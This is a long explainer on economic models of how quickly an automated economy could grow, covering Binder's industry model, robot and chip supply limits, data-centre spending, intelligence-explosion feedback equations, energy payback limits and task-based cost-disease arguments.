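At the lower end, cutting the seed money to a tenth adds just under four years, because that is how long the sector takes to grow tenfold. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, which one large technology company could afford.

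The 13% is the share of GDP that Americans now invest privately in buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats it as an upper limit, since most of the rest of GDP is consumer goods and services that an automated factory can't use. The limit is generous because much of that investment replaces capital that wears out, so diverting all of it would shrink the ordinary economy. The formula also lets the new sector buy any amount of anything, including machines that nobody yet makes in such numbers.

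### Seventy-one industries

Binder's fuller model drops that assumption and tracks 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capital allows, and the materials for new capital must come from what the other industries are producing at the time. The planner must also keep supplying people with everything they consume today.

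Whether the planner wants shoes or electricity, the quickest way to get a lot of it over a long enough period is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver on a long journey will similarly go out of the way to reach a motorway.

In Binder's solution, the machinery and metals industries double within months because they are now so small compared with what growth requires. Construction takes longer. Energy supply is the slowest to double because it is already a large industry with less spare capacity to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital for each unit of output. Every industry uses energy, so Binder takes energy output as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

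| Energy output compared with today | Years, with equipment used as at present | Years, with equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If equipment is used as it is now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same pattern. Suppose an economy makes a single all-purpose good and produces 100 units a year after replacing worn-out capital. People consume 87 units, and the other 13 become new capital. Suppose also that the economy could grow at 0.53 a year if nobody consumed anything, which is the maximum growth rate in Binder's 71-industry model. If consumption stays at 87, the surplus grows at 0.53 a year. Output reaches 200 when the surplus has risen from 13 to 113, which takes 4.1 years. It reaches 400 when the surplus has risen from 113 to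 313, which takes another 1.9 years. The third doubling takes 1.6.

Growth speeds up in this example but doesn't lead to a singularity. Total output grows at a rate of 0.07 a year at the start, 0.30 when output has doubled, and 0.41 when it has doubled again, and the rate never passes 0.53. If energy is a fair measure of output, Binder's transition would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling comes well before any one-year doubling.

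Scrapping what the economy no longer needs hardly speeds up the first doubling. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. Binder lets the planner demolish any of it and reuse the parts. Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically high share of the value, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner. People are still using most of these buildings, and a block of flats contains little that would help to build a steelworks.

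### Delays and savings

Binder then adds a delay between investing in new capital and being able to use it. With equipment running round the clock, an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four. The average delay would be roughly 0.5 years if factories took two years to build and their equipment arrived within weeks, since building materials sit unused for about half the construction time on average.

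On the path described so far, nobody's consumption rises. The share of GDP going into investment passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, compared with about 18% for American private investment today. Nobody would have to live on less than they do now. In the one-good example, investment rises from 13% of output to 56% at the first doubling while consumption stays the same. But people would have to put almost all of the gains into new factories and power stations while the country was growing richer than ever.

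Binder therefore tries two gentler assumptions. In one, consumption starts rising at a steady rate after a year's wait, because several industries have no spare output to give people sooner. Investment is then about 40 to 50% of GDP in the first two years, and even with fairly rapid growth in consumption, energy output doubles in 3.2 years instead of 2.4, before any delays. In the other, people invest at most a fixed share of GDP and consume the rest:

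| Most that people invest | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3.3 |

Each cell gives the time for the first doubling of energy output and the further time for the second. Binder puts the first doubling at four to five years across the most plausible combinations, but this relies on people saving much more than they do now. The 30% saving rate he describes as roughly today's is well above the American figure. At 20%, which is closer, the first doubling takes just under six years without delays.

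The table also shows that the second doubling isn't always much quicker than the first. With a 50% limit and a half-year delay it takes about half as long, but with a 30% limit it takes well over half as long. A low saving rate lengthens the transition and keeps holding down growth after the right factories exist. Saving more than about 70% gains almost nothing at first, because the machinery and metals industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra money.

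How much would people choose to save? The standard economic answer comes from a model by Frank Ramsey, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later:

growth rate = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is small, people save a fraction 1/η of output. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2, which means people would save between half and all of it. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists that found a mean of 1.35, which implies saving about three-quarters. With his illustrative values, the long-run growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles about every 2.2 years.

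Binder doesn't put much trust in this model, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People who feared that AI might destroy the world would see less point in saving, and new products would tempt others to spend. Rivalry between countries, however, would encourage saving. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. A government concerned about that gap might not leave saving to households.

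### How quickly factories could make robots

Binder's economy also needs robots, and it starts with almost none. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at current robot output and the supply of parts. They assumed that human engineers and workers ran the expansion.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
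|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity.

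Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, for example. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gear units between a motor and a joint that lower speed and increase turning force. A fairly simple humanoid needs six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about three million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about two million. A year's supply of both would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. If each robot worked round the clock and replaced about four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, those 500,000 would replace two million people. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

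Reducer makers can expand because their factories don't need clean rooms or the precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing plans would allow 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. A sudden surge in demand could raise this to 5 to 15 million, though manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. American synthetic rubber production during the Second World War is a precedent for both the speed and the initial wait. Output grew more than fourfold a year, but the industry still took four years to build.

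Binder cites only the surge figures, as a check on his own path, in which more than 20 million robots exist after about four years. His figure is for all the robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière count robots made per year. If humanoid output doubled every year and reached 5 to 15 million a year three years after the surge began, one more year of doubling would bring the total to about 14 to 43 million humanoids, a range that includes Binder's figure. If output after three years were only 1.5 to 3 million a year, the same calculation would give 4 to 9 million. His path is therefore consistent with the Epoch study if there is a surge, but not with the industry's current plans. Output could rise faster than in either case once robots were helping to build robot factories.

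### The argument over chips

Readers of the first part of Binder's series objected that advanced chips might be the tightest limit. They argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its lead times so long, that even heavy spending might add little output for years. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of an automated economy's capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a shortage within one of the larger industries in his tables might not show up.

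An input can be a small share of total cost and still be hard to produce in larger quantities. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them in quantity. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that making the chips for one gigawatt of data centres, about the power of a large nuclear reactor, takes a year's work from three and a half EUV machines. He put the cost of those machines at about $1.2 billion and the cost of the data centre at about $50 billion. An input-output table would record the machines as a minor expense, even though the data centre's chips can't be made without them.

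ASML made about 70 EUV machines a year at the time, and Patel expected only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. The mirrors come from Zeiss, where perhaps a thousand specialists work on them, and the light source and moving stages have their own supply chains. ASML assembles each machine, tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it together again, which takes many months. Expansion was also slow partly because suppliers chose to be cautious. They remembered earlier booms that had ended badly, and few of them believed that demand would grow as much as AI companies said.

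They have since begun to change their minds. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Together, these increases would raise output from 70 EUV machines to about 118 in 2028, more than Patel had expected in 2030. *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that even this will not satisfy customers, some of whom want to order for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further. Under these plans, the number of EUV machines in use worldwide would grow by about a quarter each year and double in about three years. That is slower than Binder's economy at full speed, but at least as fast as its first doubling.

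*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, is more pessimistic. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip output from 14% a year to only 17 or 18% over two to three years, but calls this figure a guess. Robots would add little because chip plants already run with few people apart from repair crews. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have to run real wafers repeatedly to find out why chips fail, which takes one to two years at a new plant. These delays slow growth but don't cap it, and several plants can go through them at the same time. The argument is strongest for the first few years, before any extra plants could open.

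Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a different limit, a shortage of skilled people, will restrict the growth of AI chip manufacturing until 2034, though they still find a large expansion plausible. The shortage strongly affects when full automation arrives, but it would disappear afterwards because AI could do the specialists' work.

Whether chips would hold back Binder's economy depends mostly on how much computing an artificial worker needs. In his central estimate, one server replaces about 130 workers and draws 12 kilowatts. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 1.2 million servers and 15 gigawatts. Patel estimated that 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI chips would go into data centres in 2026 alone, so on Binder's estimate the world already makes enough. After four doublings, the economy would need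 240 gigawatts, a little more than Patel thinks could be produced in 2030 if every EUV machine were used to make AI chips.

If an artificial worker needed a thousand times more computing, replacing today's American workforce would take 15,000 gigawatts, about fifteen times the capacity of the US grid. The chip shortage of 2026 is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt Binder's central estimate. AI companies are already short of chips while people still do most of the work, but some of their current chips train new models, and many answer questions that nobody would have paid a worker to answer.

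### What money has bought in the data-centre boom

Data-centre construction tests how quickly money can create physical capacity. Patel put investment in American data centres in 2026 at nearly a trillion dollars, with Amazon spending $200 billion and Google $180 billion. The total is about 3% of US GDP. In the model of the small automated sector, a 3% share would double the economy in about seven years. But data centres don't build more data centres, so each round of spending has to go to ordinary suppliers.

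Data centre buildings have gone up quickly, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. A chip plant takes two to three years to build. For a while the AI industry avoided that wait by taking over capacity that had served phones and personal computers, but by early 2026 little of that capacity was left. Google had plenty of money, but it realised too late that it needed far more chips, and its manufacturer, TSMC, could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for that year.

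Electric power has responded better. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, and lead times for some turbine blades run past 2030. Data-centre builders have turned instead to ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment that together have hundreds of gigawatts of orders. He expects about half of the new capacity at the end of the decade to bypass the grid, where permits and connection queues cause long waits. These alternatives can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, but that adds only a few cents to the hourly cost of running a chip.

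*Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the same argument and puts power generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost. If the technology companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, the extra money would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' total investment. A buyer with that much at stake can pay a supplier to expand, if the supplier knows how to and believes the orders will last.

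Transformers have been harder to get. *The semiconductor supercycle* cites the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman for waits of 24 to 30 months, and *Counting Atoms* gives 128 to 160 weeks. Both are newsletters that rely largely on other people's figures, but they agree that the waits come from shortages of a special steel and of people who can wind the coils. New production of the steel takes about five years to start. *The semiconductor supercycle* also claims that more than two-thirds of planned American AI infrastructure is idle for lack of a power connection. That share is hard to interpret because companies often plan more sites than they will build.

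Robot workers would remove one of the largest obstacles, the shortage of labour. About 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and at that rate building 100 gigawatts a year would take more than 400,000. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labour may become the most acute shortage. Robots could wire buildings and wind transformer coils at any hour. They would save less time on testing a chip process or starting a new steelworks, because much of that time is spent waiting for physical processes to finish.

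They would not remove the need to foresee demand either. Binder's planner knows from the first day which industries must grow, whereas in the chip business, Patel says, each supplier has tended to build less than its customers want, and the shortfall grows further up the chain. Binder acknowledges that investors might hesitate at first, which would add time. He also notes that the economy may already have moved towards machinery and power by the time full automation arrives, which would save time. The expansion at ASML and the new power equipment are early examples of this.

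The boom has also been easier than Binder's transition because a single industry has been buying from an economy that was otherwise growing slowly, so it could outbid other customers for chips, turbines and electricians. In the transition, mines, smelters, machine makers, builders and power companies would all be expanding at once, and each would need what the others produced. The only other customers to outbid would be consumers, whose supplies Binder's model protects.

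## When growth itself keeps speeding up

Binder's economy settles at a constant growth rate because it keeps building the same kinds of factories and robots. An economy that doubled every year would probably also spend part of its output on research. If that research made robots cheaper to build, growth would speed up, leaving more output for research that could speed it up again. This loop is the strongest argument for a singularity-like path.

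### From AI managers to tiny machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how the loop might develop in industry. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them, advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. This would require no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI could do office work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better management would raise output about threefold, and former office workers would double the number of people in manual jobs.

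The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Two of the three gains come from more or better labour, and twice as many drivers can't dig twice as much with the same excavators. The figure for firms compares the top firms with the average, and Binder's figures suggest that better management would close only part of that gap. Whatever its size, the gain would come only once. Further growth would need more workers, so the economy would have to build robots.

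In the second stage, robot factories would make more robot factories, and Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double in about a year. They calculate this in two ways. First, American manufacturers produced about half the value of their own capital in 2022, so factories that made only factories would double in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran them better. Second, they imagine a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories in a hurry would cost extra, which raises the doubling time to about a year. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years". The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

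In the last stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines could build almost anything. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Populations of some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. However, fruit flies breed that quickly only when they have plenty of food, whereas an economy would have to refine its own metals and generate its own electricity.

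Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than an explosion in software because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves more data for AI to learn from, and happens on computers. They also expect industry to move more slowly once it starts. A company that trains a better AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of robots. The technologies also improve at different speeds. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips about every two years, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take between one and four years.

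### What falling costs would do

If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. To estimate how soon that might happen, Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double elsewhere before costs halved. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy, and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. They expect robots to take between one and five.

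These numbers produce hyperbolic growth. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that costs then fall steadily as production grows:

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Length of the tenth doubling | Years until output is 1,024 times larger | When the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 | after 2.0 years |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 | after 4.8 years |
| 5 | 15 weeks | 5.8 | after 7.7 years |
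| Costs never fall | 1 year | 10 | never |

Even slow learning makes a large difference. If costs halve only once every five doublings, the economy becomes a thousand times larger in under six years instead of ten.

The calculation assumes that everything an automated economy needs gets cheaper together. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of machine or building that improved slowly could hold back the rest. Another reason for caution is that the American self-reproduction rate fell after 1947, as firms used more machinery to save labour. Firms in an automated economy would have much more reason to save on machinery, so they might do better. But past cost reductions are a poor measure of how much better, because many came from using fewer workers.

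### Research that pays for more research

Economists usually model research separately from production, since most ideas don't come from building more of the same thing. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, so a field needs ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. Growth can accelerate only if the economy can expand its research fast enough to make up for this.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek built a growth model around this problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). The model, called DHHK after their initials, contains several research fields, and progress in one can help the others. For example, better software makes AI researchers more productive at designing chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the software. Progress also raises output, and the extra output can fund more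 research.

A simplified example shows how these feedbacks combine. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips. The amount of research it can do, E, depends on the efficiency of its software (S), the efficiency of its chips (H) and the number of chips (N):

E = S × H × N

Suppose also that when research grows by 1% a year, software can keep improving by s% a year and chips by h%. Then

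growth of E = (s + h) × growth of E + growth of N

If s is 0.5 and h is 0.3, research grows five times as fast as the number of chips. This growth is steady, and it stops if the number of chips stops growing. If s + h is greater than 1, no steady growth rate can satisfy the equation, and research keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of chips.

Output adds another term. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more chips. If each 1% growth in research leads to n% growth in the number of chips, growth accelerates when

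s + h + n > 1

If s is 0.5 and h and n are each 0.3, the total is 1.1. None of the three feedbacks could cause an explosion by itself, but together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. An estimate that covers only software can therefore miss an explosion that involves the whole economy.

In DHHK's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take the model's results to mean only that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. They note that nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

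Full automation of software research is no longer a remote assumption. Anthropic said publicly that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The six years are harder to interpret, because they end at a point no real economy could reach. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while improving the main training process for an AI model takes months. If the work on chips can't get much faster, growth will stop following the accelerating path the equation describes.

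In DHHK, AI that can already do research as well as a person becomes cheaper to run, so the economy gains more and more researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. The model could understate what would happen, because AI might also become more intelligent. But an enormous number of AI researchers could still be poor at work whose results nobody can reliably score, since much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with answers a computer can check.

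### How strong the software loop is

In the simplified example, s stands for the strength of the feedback from software. Researchers usually call it r, the returns to research effort, and have tried to measure it. If r is 1.5, software efficiency doubles one and a half times whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. (This is a different number from the exponent r in the equation for hyperbolic growth.)

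Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1.

AI could do the work of a very large number of researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers a day, give or take a factor of ten. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

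Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues put the averages from that work into the equation

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is software efficiency and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of improvement takes five weeks. If nothing changed, the equation would reach infinity about two months after that.

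The evidence for this timetable is thin. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r includes values well below 1, and in one it goes down to 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate each other's work. Some of the gains attributed to researchers probably came from larger computers, since companies were buying much more computing at the same time. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r look too high.

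If λ is really 1, the result depends on whether the estimate of β or of r is correct. If β is correct, r is 0.99 and there is no explosion. If r is still about 1.4, there is an explosion, but progress takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster.

Physical limits appear early even in this loop. The third doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation takes about 2.6 months, less time than some training runs for leading models. Developers can avoid part of that delay by improving a model after its main training. If useful experiments had to grow along with the models, developers would have a bigger problem, because the limited data available suggest that software alone could not then cause an explosion.

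In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single value of r combines two kinds of progress. AI can do more research on each computer, or it can learn to do research tasks that used to need people. An explosion needs both to happen fast enough. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with the tasks it can't do, and an AI that takes on more tasks with the same computers has less computing power for each one.

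Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the returns to capability and 1.07 for the returns to efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, and the likely range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Across the whole range of uncertainty, 49% of Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would do the most to settle the question, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The simulations leave out possible shortages of computing for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high.

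None of these estimates measures how quickly factories could multiply. A company can install better software on all its computers almost at once, but a better smelter design produces no metal until someone has built the smelter. An r above 1 would still matter to industry, because AI might learn to control robots sooner and could design better factories. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time.

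### The shortest possible doubling time

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder estimates how short physical doubling times could become after decades of engineering progress. Binder focuses on energy, the industry that most limits growth under today's technology.

The key quantity is energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all of its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day and would double in about a week. In general,

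growth rate ≤ 1/payback time

An electric economy using today's solar technology would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years, which would be wasteful in an economy that doubled every few weeks.

Binder therefore designs a system to last one year. The panels are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it as the iron rusts. Aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Building the system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers on average. A watt is one joule per second, so after 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, the system has delivered as much energy as it took to build.

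Almost two-thirds of that energy goes into the lines and other electrical equipment. Better ways of making materials could reduce the total, but thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum. If every material in the system reached its minimum, the payback time would still be 3.4 days.

These figures leave out the factories. A smelter makes aluminium for the lines, but it also took energy to build. Binder calculates how long a machine has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into the machine itself. For an aluminium smelter this takes 16 days. In today's economy, a smelter runs for decades and the energy used to build it hardly matters. In an economy that grows at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so it has had much less time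 to repay that energy. The payback time therefore gets longer as growth gets faster:

payback time = T + gX

T is the payback time if factories cost nothing, which is 10.4 days. X depends on how much energy each of 36 production processes uses and how long its machines take to repay their own energy, and comes to 154. Since growth can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies

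Xg² + Tg = 1

The answer is about 0.054 a day, or one doubling every 13 days. Without the factories, it would have been one every seven.

### Why delays matter more at high speed

Materials also have to travel, and even robots would need two or three weeks to build most of the factories in Binder's design. An economy that doubles every year grows by only 2% in ten days, while one that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold. The lag formula used earlier for construction delays shows what a ten-day wait does at different speeds:

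| Doubling time without any delay | Doubling time with a ten-day delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year and 1 week |
| 30 days | 36 days |
| 7 days | 12 days |
| 1 day | 4.6 days |

The same effect appears in Binder's designs. Without storage or long power lines, a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it in 1.7 days, but an average delay of 1.8 days cuts its maximum growth rate almost in half. The 1,000-kilometre system has a longer average delay of 2.4 days but loses only about a sixth of its growth rate, because it would grow more slowly even without the delay. These comparisons leave out the factories. Beyond a certain point, better panels hardly speed up growth unless transport and construction also get faster.

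When Binder counts both factories and construction time, the doubling time of the 1,000-kilometre system rises from 13 days to 16. Four designs give doubling times between 9 and 23 days. Allowing up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain gives doubling times of about ten days to a month.

Parts of the design are uncertain. Nobody yet makes the new solar cells on a large scale, and the battery's catalyst has to last a year but has only worked for hundreds of hours in tests. Claude estimated the materials and construction time for each factory, but the result doesn't depend heavily on those estimates. When Binder assumed factories as capital-intensive as today's, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32.

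A larger uncertainty is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. If every other industry kept today's methods, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take more than five months to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting could grow much faster, but is less sure about chips, robots and vehicles, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. A doubling time of ten days to a month is therefore a limit set by energy, and the whole economy might never reach it.

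Nanotechnology would not easily get around this limit. Tiny machines would still have to store power overnight and transport it, and Binder expects these needs to keep doubling times at a few weeks. Energy supply could perhaps double in several days if the machines did all their work where the sunlight fell. Algae already double in hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

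### How much room there is to grow

The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth with the new panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times today's energy capture, or between eleven and twelve doublings. No government is likely to cover all its farmland and forests, so the practical limit would probably come sooner.

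Some materials could run short earlier. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, after only two or three doublings. Seawater could supply more iodine, and different solar cells might not need caesium. Copper would become a serious constraint only when panels covered most of the land.

With so few doublings available, acceleration can't continue for long. Suppose an automated economy starts by doubling once a year, and its energy use grows in step with output. If costs never fall, it reaches Binder's land limit after a little more than eight years. If costs halve with every three doublings, it gets there in just over four years. Its doubling time by then is about seven and a half weeks, still longer than the limit Binder calculated from energy payback. If costs halve with every doubling, the doubling time falls to a month in under two years.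 Even if the doubling time then stopped falling, the economy would reach the land limit about five months later.

Davidson and Hadshar allow much more time for learning in *The Industrial Explosion*. They calculate that the number of humanoid robots could grow from under 100,000 to 100 trillion, about 30 doublings, and that doubling times could fall to hours along the way. But the world has very few robots today, whereas it already has a great many mines and power stations. If those could double only eight to twelve times before energy ran short, they would have far fewer chances to get cheaper.

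Software may have much more room to improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could make computing about ten trillion times more effective, or 43 doublings. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on guesses about how efficiently people learn and how much better than a brain a program could be. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the 43rd doubling would take about two minutes. The time needed to train and test new systems would almost certainly slow progress long before then.

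Expanding into space could raise the physical limit. Collecting all the Sun's light would provide about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth, enough for another 30 doublings. After that, Ord expects expansion beyond the solar system to be slow, adding resources only in proportion to the volume of space reached.

On Earth, the fastest industrial growth would come near the end of the expansion. If costs halved with every three doublings, the economy would grow for about four years before its doubling time fell to two months. By then it would be about 200 times its original size.

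## Tasks that stay human as a brake on growth

The growth rates so far are based on the assumption that machines can do all the work. Some economists expect people to keep doing part of it for decades, and think this would limit how fast the economy can grow. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops this argument in detail using seventy years of US data. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), in the Summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, presents it to a wider audience. Charles Jones is a Stanford economist who went on leave in mid-2026 to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*.

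### Why the slowest tasks matter most

The argument builds on Baumol's point about weak links, known as cost disease. A string quartet takes the same number of players and the same time to perform as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that the same thing happens to whole sectors. Farming and manufacturing, where productivity has grown quickly, often shrink as a share of GDP, while sectors with slower productivity growth, perhaps including many services, take up more of it.

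Jones gives computing as an example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use vastly more computing than they did then, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

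In this model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It applies here between tasks rather than between labour and machinery. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks.

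The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5. Suppose people do a share m of the tasks and produce an amount y of each, while machines produce z of each of the others. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = m/y + (1 − m)/z

Imagine an economy where people do everything and produce one unit of each task, so that Y = 1. Machines then take over half of the tasks and produce unlimited amounts. The last term disappears, and output rises to y/m = 1/0.5, or 2. The workers who used to do those tasks can now help with the other half, which doubles y and raises output to 4. For any σ below 1, output after the workers have moved is

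Y = m^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks that stay human (m) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |

According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, Jones's article gives a much smaller figure, a 19% rise in GDP if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs. The task model gives the same figure if σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output could rise as much as 2.4-fold. Most of the possible gain in this example comes from people changing jobs, which takes time.

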